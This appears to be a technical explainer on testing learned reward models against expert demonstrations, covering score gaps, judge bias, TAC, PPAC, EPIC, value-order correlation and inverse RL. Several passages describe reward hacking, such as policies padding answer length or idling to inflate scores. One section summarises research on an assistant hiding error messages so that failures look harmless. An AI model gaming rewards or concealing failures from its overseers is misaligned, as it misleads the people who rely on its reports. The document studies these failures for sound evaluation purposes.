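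To compute the confidence interval, we subtract the expert's score from the trained policy's at each starting point and measure the spread of the differences. If the differences average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 4, then 100 starting points give a standard error of 0.4 and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.3. With five starting points, the interval runs from −3.5 to 6.5. Ibarz and colleagues had only three to nine demonstration episodes per game, and the five for Hero ranged from 35,155 to 99,320 points.

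Those five episodes contain almost 33,000 steps, but the steps within an episode depend on one another, so the sample size is still five. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how badly the wrong unit of analysis can mislead, using experiments in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. A reanalysis of individual choices found strong evidence that models favour their own text (z = 3.9). But results varied much more between pairs of models than chance in individual choices would explain, and a test on those pairs found no clear effect (p = 0.14).

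The interval also covers only one reward model and one training run. A second run may lead to a different exploit and a different gap.

An average gap near zero can hide serious disagreements. If the expert outscores the agent by 0.5 on 90 tasks and loses by 4 on the other ten, the expert leads by only 0.05 on average. A judge still needs to decide which trajectory is better on each of those ten tasks.

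### Finding the steps where the expert loses score

Potential shaping can move score from one step to another without changing which policy is best, so an expert's lowest-scoring steps may not point to errors in the reward model. A safer method is to compare the expert's total score from a given state onward with what the trained policy would have scored from the same state.

Let V(s) be the trained policy's expected score under R-hat when it starts from state s, on the same scale as J. At step t of the recording, the expert's loss is

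loss = V(sₜ) − [ (1 − γ) × R-hat(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × V(sₜ₊₁) ]

The first term is the trained policy's expected score from this state. The bracket is the expected score if the expert's action is taken first and the trained policy then takes over. If we multiply each loss by γᵗ and add up the results, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving V(s₀) minus the expert's total score. The average of this difference over the demonstrations is the score gap. This identity is called the performance difference lemma.

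In the earlier coding example, with γ = 0.9, the trained policy patches around the bug and scores 0.6. The expert runs the tests first and scores 0.5, because the reward model wrongly assigns the test run a reward of −4. If the trained policy, like the expert, would earn 1 at every step after the tests had been run, the expert's loss at the test run is 0.6 − (0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1. This is the whole gap between the two scores, and the later losses are zero.

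Adding a potential of 10 to every state after the test run raises the test run's score by 9 and lowers each later score by 1.

| | Score of test run | Score of each later step | Expert's total | Loss at test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With potential added | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The raw scores in the second row make the test run look like the expert's best step, but the loss still identifies it as the disputed step.

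To estimate V, developers restart the trained policy several times from each recorded state. This is feasible in a simulator or a software sandbox, but not in an operating theatre. For a written answer, they can have the model continue from the expert's first paragraph, then from the first two, and so on, and score each completed answer.

Chakrabarty and colleagues did something similar with machine-written passages that professional writers had improved, making about eight edits to each. They undid the edits, put them back one at a time, and scored every version. The median score rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale with each edit, although the reward model had been trained only on passages with none or all of the edits. An edit that lowered the score would give a judge one specific change to assess.

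But learned rewards are less reliable over short stretches than long ones. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with actual game scores and found closer agreement over 1,000 steps than over 25. In the game Q*bert, a model trained on human choices failed to distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but it tracked the score well over long stretches. The clips sent to the judge should therefore be long enough to show the outcome.

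### Asking a judge

The judge compares the expert's and the trained policy's continuations from the same state, without knowing which is which, and can call them equal. The sample should also include some undisputed pairs, because choosing only the pairs with the largest losses tends to select noise. The undisputed pairs also show how often the judge disagrees with the reward model in general.

Large score differences deserve attention first. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine professional writers to rank passages, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring passage only 55% of the time if the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time if they differed by more than 3 points. If a judge usually agrees with the reward model on ordinary pairs that differ by 3 points, but sides with the expert on disputed pairs with the same difference, the reward model has a problem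 specific to comparisons with the expert.

Language models are cheap judges, but they tend to favour text written by language models. In the data from *AI-AI Bias* (2024) that Żatuchin reanalysed, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. When a human expert is compared with a trained language model, this bias favours the trained model. Reward models are usually built from language models too, so a language model judge may repeat the reward model's error instead of catching it.

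Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, on one set of pairs contrasting human and machine writing, GPT-4o agreed with the reference judgement only 7.5% of the time, while OpenAI's newer o3 agreed 67.7% of the time. Today's models may be better, but developers should first compare any model they use as a judge with skilled people on a sample. They should also show the judge every pair in both orders, as Wiliński and colleagues did, counting a changed answer as a tie. In the runs where Żatuchin could measure the effect of order, it alone decided between 8% and 84% of the choices.

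### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Human judges can be misled by what they don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who judges an AI assistant's software installations from a log. It defines overestimation error as how far the person's estimate of a trajectory's total reward exceeds the true total, and underestimation error as how far the estimate falls below it.

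In one example, the assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation may look harmless. In another, a successful installation prints nothing, so the person can't tell whether the assistant installed the software or skipped it. If success is worth 10, skipping is worth 0, and the person thinks success has a 30% chance, they estimate the value at 3. When the installation succeeded, the underestimation error is 7.

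Lang and colleagues compare a truly optimal policy with one that only looks optimal to the person. They prove that, if the state fully determines what the person sees, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means increasing overestimation while looking better than the optimal policy. Overjustification means reducing underestimation while lowering true reward, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants.

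A judge who sees the same logs as the people who trained the reward model will probably underrate an expert who works quietly and prefer the trained policy, and developers will wrongly conclude that the expert was the problem. Collecting more judgements may not help. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so even unlimited comparisons can't show a difference in value between the two outcomes.

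The theorem also requires the optimal policy as its reference. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he believes it would fail with an arbitrary reference policy. We can still measure both errors with an expert as the reference, but there is no guarantee that the trained policy shows either failure.

Since only the disputed pairs need judging, developers can give the judge much more information than the original labellers had, such as the files, the test results and the state of the system afterwards. But *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that a person may see everything and still be unable to work out the features that matter. Automated judges have similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes systems that grade an agent from the final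 screen and the user's instruction and produce both false positives and false negatives.

### Reading the result

The table assumes that the judge saw enough and that the deliberately bad behaviour scored well below the expert's.

| Score gap | Judge prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Expert | The reward model is wrong about the expert's behaviour, the trained policy's, or both. The anchor shows which. |
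| Clearly positive | Trained policy | The expert is not ideal on these tasks. The model's ranking stands. |
| Clearly positive | Neither | The model rewards something the judge considers irrelevant, such as length. |
| Near zero | Expert | The model misses the expert's advantage, and its combined error is about as large as that advantage. |
| Near zero | Neither | There is no sign of a fault on the expert's behaviour. Anything better than the expert remains unchecked. |
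| Clearly negative | Expert | The model ranks the two correctly, but training failed to find the better behaviour. |
| Clearly negative | Trained policy | The model is wrong, perhaps because it overvalues the expert's style. |

Only the first row supports the original suspicion that the reward model steers the agent away from good behaviour. If the score gap is clearly negative and the judge prefers the expert, a new reward model would not help, but first training the policy to imitate the demonstrations might.

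### Length, style and discounting

A real positive gap can have little to do with the expert's skill. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a policy trained on one reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, which human experts found too wordy. That reward model would score a concise expert below the policy. The reward model would be at fault, but we couldn't tell from the gap how it scores the substance of the expert's answers.

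Style can also hide a fault in the reward model. *ExpertGenQA* (2025) reports that rephrasing machine-written instructions to sound human greatly raised their scores under Skywork-Reward-27B. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a smaller Skywork model agreed with the reference judgement on 90.3% of writing pairs contrasting human and machine text, but on only 34% of pairs where skilled human writers wrote both passages. Under such a model, an expert's answer could pass the check just by sounding human. To separate style from substance, developers can rewrite both answers to the same length and style without changing their content, then score them again and attribute the change in the gap to style.

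Trajectory length causes a different problem when the model scores every step. Suppose the model adds an otherwise harmless 0.1 to each step, and the expert finishes in 30 steps while the trained policy takes 50. Without discounting, the policy's 20 extra steps raise its total by 2 points relative to the expert's. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by comparing clips that were all 25 steps long. To compare whole trajectories, one can extend the shorter one by repeating a "finished" state until the lengths match, provided the model scores that state on the same scale.

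The discount factor can create a gap even if the reward model is perfect. In the coding example, the true J is γ for testing first and 0.6 for patching, regardless of γ. With γ = 0.9, the expert, who tests first, scores 0.3 higher than patching, but with γ = 0.5 the expert scores 0.1 lower. An expert who works toward later results will look bad whenever the check uses a shorter horizon than the expert did. Computing the gap with several discount factors shows whether it comes from the horizon or the reward.

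### Demonstrations as preferred examples

Many methods train the reward model to prefer expert demonstrations, which is the preference the check is supposed to test for. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model learned from choices between clips. In one version, they matched every clip in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without any human labelling.

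The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds rewards by chance, and made no significant difference in most other games. They hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrators averaged only 38 points and never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks.

Language-model researchers later adopted the same assumption. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes a 2024 method called SPIN, which assumes that demonstrations are always better than the model's own answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents reward learning from demonstrations as an option for tasks with no checkable answer.

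In the version Zeng and colleagues describe, the demonstrations are treated as preferred and the current model's answers as rejected in each round. They call this reasonable "under the assumption that expert data are of high quality". Adding these pairs to ordinary comparisons raised their reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 71.15% to 72.63%. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly.

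Training a reward model this way makes it score demonstrations highly. Wiliński and colleagues note that, with a flexible enough model, the learned score ranks answers by how much more likely the expert is to give them than the policy that supplied the rejected answers. This score measures how typical an answer is of the expert, which may differ from how good it is. If the expert opens 60% of answers with a greeting and the policy opens 20% that way, a greeting alone can add log 3, or about 1.1 points, to the score. Held-out demonstrations from the same expert will contain the same greetings, so the check needs a different expert or a reward model trained without the first expert's demonstrations.

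Even a reward that initially scores the expert higher can come to favour the model being trained on it. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a simple reward to distinguish demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from a small language model's answers. They then froze the reward and trained the small model on it. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the chance that a held-out demonstration outscored one of its answers fell to 7.6%. They treat this reversal as a warning sign. The cause, visible in the reward's coefficients, was a bonus for length.

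A separate language-model judge also found that this training made the small model worse. Its win rate against the original, excluding ties, fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. When Wiliński and colleagues instead kept refitting the reward to the model's latest answers, demonstrations outscored those answers about 54% of the time, answer length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

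## Published tests of reward models that use expert behaviour

Most published tests of reward models check whether the model scores better behaviour above worse behaviour. The correct order comes from a person's ranking, the expert's actions, a known true reward, or the passage of time in a video. The source of this order largely determines which mistakes about an expert a test can catch.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

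Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. The inputs are a person's ranking of some trajectories and the reward function and discount factor under test. For each pair of trajectories, one checks whether the reward function gives the higher total to the one the person preferred. If there are no ties,

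TAC = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A correction called Kendall's tau-b deals with ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs of options, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

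Potential shaping doesn't affect TAC if both trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The trajectories should also be varied, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest human demonstrations as one source.

If the ranking includes expert trajectories, TAC can detect when a reward model undervalues them. In the earlier three-option example, the original scores put A, B and C in reverse order, so TAC is −1. After developers correct C's score, only A and B are in the wrong order, and TAC rises to (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. But an error involving the expert affects TAC less as the ranking grows, because every pair counts equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If the model's only mistake is to score one ordinary trajectory above the expert's, TAC is (65 − 1) / 66, or 0.97, even though an agent trained on that model could learn the ordinary behaviour instead of the expert's.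 The pairs that involve the expert are therefore worth reporting separately.

In a user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small game about finding food and water. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. The "expert" ranking came from the game's performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well TAC works when an expert makes mistakes.

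A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgements of video clips. In it, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen TAC and 20% otherwise. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors were about 20 percentage points.

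The number of comparisons TAC needs seems to depend on the task. In the food-and-water game, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper about a racing simulator, reports that TAC reliably predicts preferences between trained agents only above a certain dataset size. The paper's experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for TAC to help much.

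### A chain of policies leading to the expert

A person can only rank so many trajectories. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, generate behaviour of intermediate quality automatically. Their test is called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC. It starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, and assumes that all the preferred ones come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. The test then has five steps:

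1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred trajectories. The value Q(s, a) is the total true reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert would.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Multiply this policy's probability for each action by exp(Q(s, a) / α), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeat. The policy gradually moves towards the expert's, in larger steps if α is smaller.
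4. Choose K policies along the way, run each from the recorded starting states, and rank them by their average total under the reward model.
5. Compute the rank correlation between that ranking and the order of the chain, and average it over the starting states.

The first step relies on methods for inferring an expert's goals from behaviour, which the next section covers.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent fetches a key and opens a door to reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The preferred trajectories came from fully trained agents and the rejected ones came from half-trained agents. The five reward functions ranged from perfect to useless.

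| Reward function | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

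PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the correct ones, and TAC (which Wang and colleagues call "Trajectory Alignment Consistency") does not. But the test was hard for TAC because it used trajectories from only two policies of clearly different quality, and even a flawed reward can rank those correctly. Ranking a more varied set of trajectories, as Muslimani and colleagues recommend, would have made TAC a fairer baseline.

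In the last row, a constant reward ranks the DoorKey policies almost exactly backwards, even though it contains no information about quality. Trajectory length is again the likely reason, because the expert reaches the goal in the fewest steps and so collects a positive constant the fewest times.

PPAC detects undervaluation well when the policies in the chain differ in how often they choose the undervalued behaviour. Suppose the expert chooses A, which the model scores at 5, and the rejected behaviour is B, which it scores at 6. A policy that chooses A with probability p then has an expected score of 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p. Policies closer to the expert choose A more often and therefore score lower, so PPAC is −1.

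The test is much weaker when only the last policy in the chain has learned the skill in question. The HalfCheetah chain had 20 policies, and swapping the top two lowers the rank correlation by only 0.0015, while even the true reward fell short of a perfect score by 0.013. A reward model could therefore score the expert below the next-best policy without anyone noticing.

The assumption that the expert is optimal roughly held in these experiments, because the "expert" was an agent trained on the true reward. A human expert's bad habits would become part of the chain. If a surgeon makes an unnecessary movement, policies nearer the end of the chain make it more often. A correct reward model scores those policies lower for it, which reduces the model's PPAC score. The chain also ends at the expert, so it contains no policy better than the expert's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high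 PPAC score is informative only within the coverage of the trajectories they start from.

The chain can be in the wrong order even when the expert is perfect. Updates in step 3 do not always raise the policy's true value, contrary to Proposition 3.4 of Wang and colleagues. In a small counterexample, an agent can choose a safe option worth 0.5 or a risky option that leads to a second choice between a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0. The expert chooses the risky option and then the right action, so the expert's action values are 1 for the risky option and 0.5 for the safe one.

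The starting policy takes the risk half the time and then acts correctly only 5% of the time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. One update with α = 1 raises the chance of taking the risk to 62%, but raises the chance of then acting correctly to only 12.5%. The policy's value falls to 0.267 because it follows the expert into a difficult situation more often but still usually acts wrongly there. The next update raises the value to 0.339, but a correct reward model would still lose marks for ranking the first two policies correctly.

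### Scoring human play in Atari games

An older test scored recordings of a person playing well and badly on purpose. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed Bayesian REX, which learns many plausible reward functions instead of one. It starts from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, which give 66 comparisons. A neural network summarises each game screen as 64 features, and each reward function is a weighted sum of them. The method then samples 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that explain the ranking well under the Bradley–Terry formula.

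Each set of weights gives a total score for a recording. Brown and colleagues report the average of these totals and a lower bound, which is the 5th percentile. One of them played two games in four different styles, with equally long recordings within each game:

| Game | Style of play | Average | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
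| Beam Rider | Adversarial: moves and fires but tries not to hit enemies | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Pessimal: never fires and seeks out enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro | Periodic: passes cars, then lets them pass | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro | Neutral: stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Enduro | Ram: drives fast into other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

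Both measures rank the styles correctly in both games. The adversarial recording is a useful control because it looks like real play but earns few points. The Enduro result is better evidence about unfamiliar good play than the Beam Rider result, because the good Enduro recording scored more than twice as many points as the best training recording (177 against 84), while the good Beam Rider recording scored fewer than the best training recording for that game (1,092 against 1,332). However, there was only one recording of each style.

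In another Beam Rider comparison, the learned reward undervalued the better agent. Brown and colleagues scored the first 2,000 steps of two agents, one trained on the real game score and one trained on the learned reward. The first earned 2,135 points and the second 649, but the learned reward functions gave them average scores of 36.7 and 68.1 respectively. If we treat the first agent as the expert, this is a large positive score gap in favour of a much worse policy. The lower bounds, 19.5 and 38.1, were also in the wrong order, so the spread among the sampled reward functions did not reveal the error. These functions all used the same 64 features and the same 12 recordings, so they could easily share a mistake.

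In Breakout, the lower bound itself caused a skilled agent to be undervalued. The agent, trained on the learned reward, scored 401 points but had a lower bound of −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored nothing and had a lower bound of 1. The best training recording scored only 32 points, so the ranking contained no evidence about whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added one run of each policy to the ranking, with the skilled agent at the top and the idle policy at the bottom. The agent's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. Evidently, a single ranked example of excellent play can make a large difference, at least when the features already capture what makes it excellent.

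The lower bound had mixed results as a way of detecting exploits. In Beam Rider, an idle policy survived for almost 100,000 steps and had a higher average than any of the four trained agents, but its lower bound was −1,557. In Seaquest, however, the idle policy's bound was 843, while the best agent's was about 25. Long survival also inflated the average in Space Invaders. A recording in which the player hid behind a barrier for 938 steps and scored nothing received an average of 83.0, compared with 56.2 for one that earned 315 points in 728 steps. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the recording that earned points had the higher average, 34.6 to 32.4.

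### Distances from a true reward

If the true reward is available, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping from both reward functions. If s′ is the next state, the adjusted reward is

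R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ]

where A, S and S′ are actions and states drawn independently at random. A potential that adds to the reward for entering s′ subtracts the same discounted amount from the rewards for leaving it, so the two effects cancel. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution:

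EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The choice of coverage can decide the result. In the three-option example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 6 and 1. After the developers have corrected C's score, the model's scores are 5, 6 and 1.

| Share of A, B and C in the coverage | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 49%, 50% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
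| 50%, 49%, 1% | −0.48 | 0.86 |

Both rows show the same reward model, which looks nearly perfect when the expert's choice is rare in the coverage and very poor when that choice is common.

However, the coverage needs to include ordinary behaviour as a reference point, as well as the expert's behaviour. If the model scored everything the expert does 5 points too low, the correlation over the expert's transitions alone would still be 1 and the distance would be 0, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

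Gleave and colleagues' guarantee also requires broader coverage. Their Theorem 4.9, in terms of J, is

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K works like the earlier coverage ratio, but it applies at every time step and to two policies, the ideal one and the one that is best under the learned reward. Expert behaviour can help cover the first, but the guarantee is empty if the second makes even one transition that is missing from the coverage.

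EPIC needs a true reward to compare against, which mostly limits it to benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest instead using a proxy reward trained on a large amount of human data, or comparing several learned rewards with each other, because they expect a large cluster of similar rewards to be more likely to be right. Neither helps much with undervaluation if all the data describes ordinary behaviour, because the proxy or the whole cluster may then undervalue the expert too.

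EPIC also has a practical problem with learned rewards. Its random draws combine unrelated states, so the reward model has to score impossible events, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with a distance called DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did, partly because it keeps the comparison close to the reward model's training data. A check on expert behaviour can reasonably leave out impossible transitions, but it must keep possible ones that are unlike the training data.

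In theory, potential shaping shouldn't affect STARC, a later distance in this family. But in Wang and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the true reward with potential shaping had a STARC distance of 0.67 from the true reward, while the reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal had a distance of 0.25.

### Scores that rise along expert videos

Robot reward models are often vision-language models that watch a video and estimate how much of the task is complete. Expert videos can test these estimates without manual labels, because an expert should be closer to finishing in later frames. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, turned this idea into a test called value-order correlation (VOC), which is the rank correlation between each frame's predicted progress and its position in the video. If every frame scores higher than the one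 before, VOC is 1.

Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro each video with all frames but the first shuffled. VOC averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a dataset of human-operated robot demonstrations, and −0.85 on RoboNet, where the robots moved without a human operator. Shuffling was essential because, when the frames were in their original order, the model tended to predict steady progress whatever the video showed, and the VOC scores of successful and failed attempts had almost the same distribution.

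This failure is possible because VOC only compares frames within a single video, and only by order. Suppose a model's progress estimate rises steadily from 10% to 30% during an expert's successful attempt and from 20% to 90% during a failed one. VOC is 1 for both videos, even though the model scores the failure much higher. A high VOC on expert videos therefore doesn't show how the model scores failures or whether it undervalues the expert's performance as a whole.

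Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures and partial successes. They labelled when the robot gained or lost progress, for instance by knocking over a shelf it had just filled. As a control, they added a clock that ignores the video and simply reports how much time has passed. The results for the clock and five of the systems were:

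| System | VOC | Ranking of final results | Detection of lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The third column is the rank correlation between the final score and how much of the task the robot completed. F1 combines the share of real losses a system detects with the share of its reported losses that are real. A perfect score is 1. The clock has the best VOC but is useless on the other measures. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best F1, but it missed three quarters of the losses.

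The best systems are much better at ranking finished attempts than at following progress from moment to moment. GPT-6.1 Sol's final score picked out the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time. VLAC-Cut was less reliable. Liang and colleagues looked at failures where the robot made the right movements without the right effect, or put an object in the wrong place, and VLAC-Cut gave at least half of them a final score as high as that of a typical completed attempt.

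These errors are mostly overvaluations, but the same benchmark also contains evidence of undervaluation. The median specialised system registered a loss of progress in a quarter of the moments when the robot was advancing. VOC can catch such errors in an expert's video. If the expert pulls the gripper back to get a better hold, a model that measures distance to the goal may lower its score, and VOC falls. The agent may then learn not to adjust its grip if developers use the score as the reward itself, but the best policy stays the same if they use it only as a potential for shaping.

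Other recent work tests success and failure separately. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes and uses a different measure for retries, where the score should drop and then recover. *Robometer* (2026) includes dropped objects, stalled attempts and smooth performances of the wrong task. These tests are still needed even if a policy improves when trained on the reward model. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a better policy does not by itself prove that the reward tracks progress faithfully. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed visual reward could increase both the robot's successes and how often it handled the wrong object.

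*RoboValue* (2026) may have the most useful design for detecting undervaluation. Along with expert demonstrations, it includes attempts where the robot makes an error and carries on, makes an error and corrects it, or completes the subtasks in a different but equally valid order. A subtask should add about the same amount to the score in any valid order. If it adds less when the order differs from the expert's, the reward model has learned the demonstrator's routine and would undervalue an ideal agent that works differently.

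## Inverse reinforcement learning as a second opinion

Many of the tests so far need someone to say which behaviour is better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses only the demonstrations and looks for rewards under which no policy would do better than the expert. A reward found this way comes from different data than a reward model trained on comparisons, so the two may not share mistakes.

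### Feature matching

An influential early method, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, describes each state by a list of numbers called features, φ(s), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, set out how it works. If F(π) is the average of the features over a policy's visits, then

R(s) = w · φ(s), and therefore J(π, R) = w · F(π)

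The method starts with an arbitrary policy. It then chooses weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is small.

Suppose a coding agent has two features, both between 0 and 1: how often its code passes the tests, and how short the code is.

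| | Passes tests | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| First policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second policy | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The expert differs from the first policy by (0.4, −0.1), so the first weights point in that direction: 0.97 for passing tests and −0.24 for brevity. The brevity weight is negative only because the first policy happened to write shorter code than the expert. The second policy, trained on these weights, writes long code that nearly always passes, and it outscores the expert by 0.12. This positive score gap means the weights can't be right if the expert is optimal. Under the next weights, 0.66 and 0.75, the expert scores 0.19 higher than both policies. Each round of the method is in effect a score-gap test of the latest reward.

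When the method stops, some mixture of its policies has nearly the same average features as the expert. If the two averages differ by a vector of length 0.05, the mixture's reward is within 0.05 of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1, including the unknown true ones. This guarantee covers the behaviour but not the recovered weights, which Castro and colleagues describe as unreliable. The guarantee is enough for imitating the expert, but checking a reward model requires the weights.

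### The maximum-entropy method

Real experts vary their behaviour and make mistakes. The maximum-entropy method uses this variation. It assumes that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of randomness. If the same choices always lead to the same result, as they do in writing text, then the probability of a trajectory is

probability = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all trajectories from the same start. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on fine-tuning language models, credits the formula to Ziebart's work of 2010. Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best fit is again the one where the policy's average features equal the expert's.

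In the three-option example, suppose the expert chooses A 80 times, B 18 times and C twice over 100 tasks. Z cancels in ratios, so A's reward exceeds B's by log(80/18) = 1.5, and B's exceeds C's by log(18/2) = 2.2. The original reward model ranked the options in the opposite order, with A 1 point below B and C half a point above B.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also points out the connection with the Bradley–Terry formula. Under a reward fitted this way, the formula gives a probability of 80 / (80 + 18), or 82%, that A is preferred to B. Rewards from demonstrations and from comparisons are therefore on the same scale if the expert's choices and the labellers' judgements are equally noisy, which there is no particular reason to expect.

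If the expert always picks A, raising A's reward improves the fit however high that reward already is, and B and C could rank in either order. We can therefore learn less about the alternatives from a more consistent expert.

### Why many rewards fit the same expert

Any expert is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies then earn the same. This is also true of any other constant reward, as long as all runs have the same length. The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the expert is optimal.

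Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a formula from 2000 that generates this set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Choose any number V for each state and step, and any penalty A of zero or more for each action. Then

R(s, a) = V(s) − average V of the next state − A(s, a) if the expert never takes a in s

The V terms are potential shaping. The penalties can have any size, including zero. The demonstrations determine only which actions carry no penalty.

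With one step and an expert who always picks A, the feasible rewards are those where no option scores above A, so the original scores of 5, 6 and 6.5 are infeasible. The scores 10, 6 and 6.5 are feasible, although C's true reward is 1. Demonstrations can reveal that the model undervalues A relative to the others, but not that it has B and C in the wrong order. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes the more general point that the feasible set can include rewards that make a given non-expert policy optimal, nearly optimal or very bad.

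Castro and colleagues give a proof with three actions that lead to three different states. The expert takes the first action, and one of the remaining two is far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the expert's state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choice perfectly but doesn't capture that difference.

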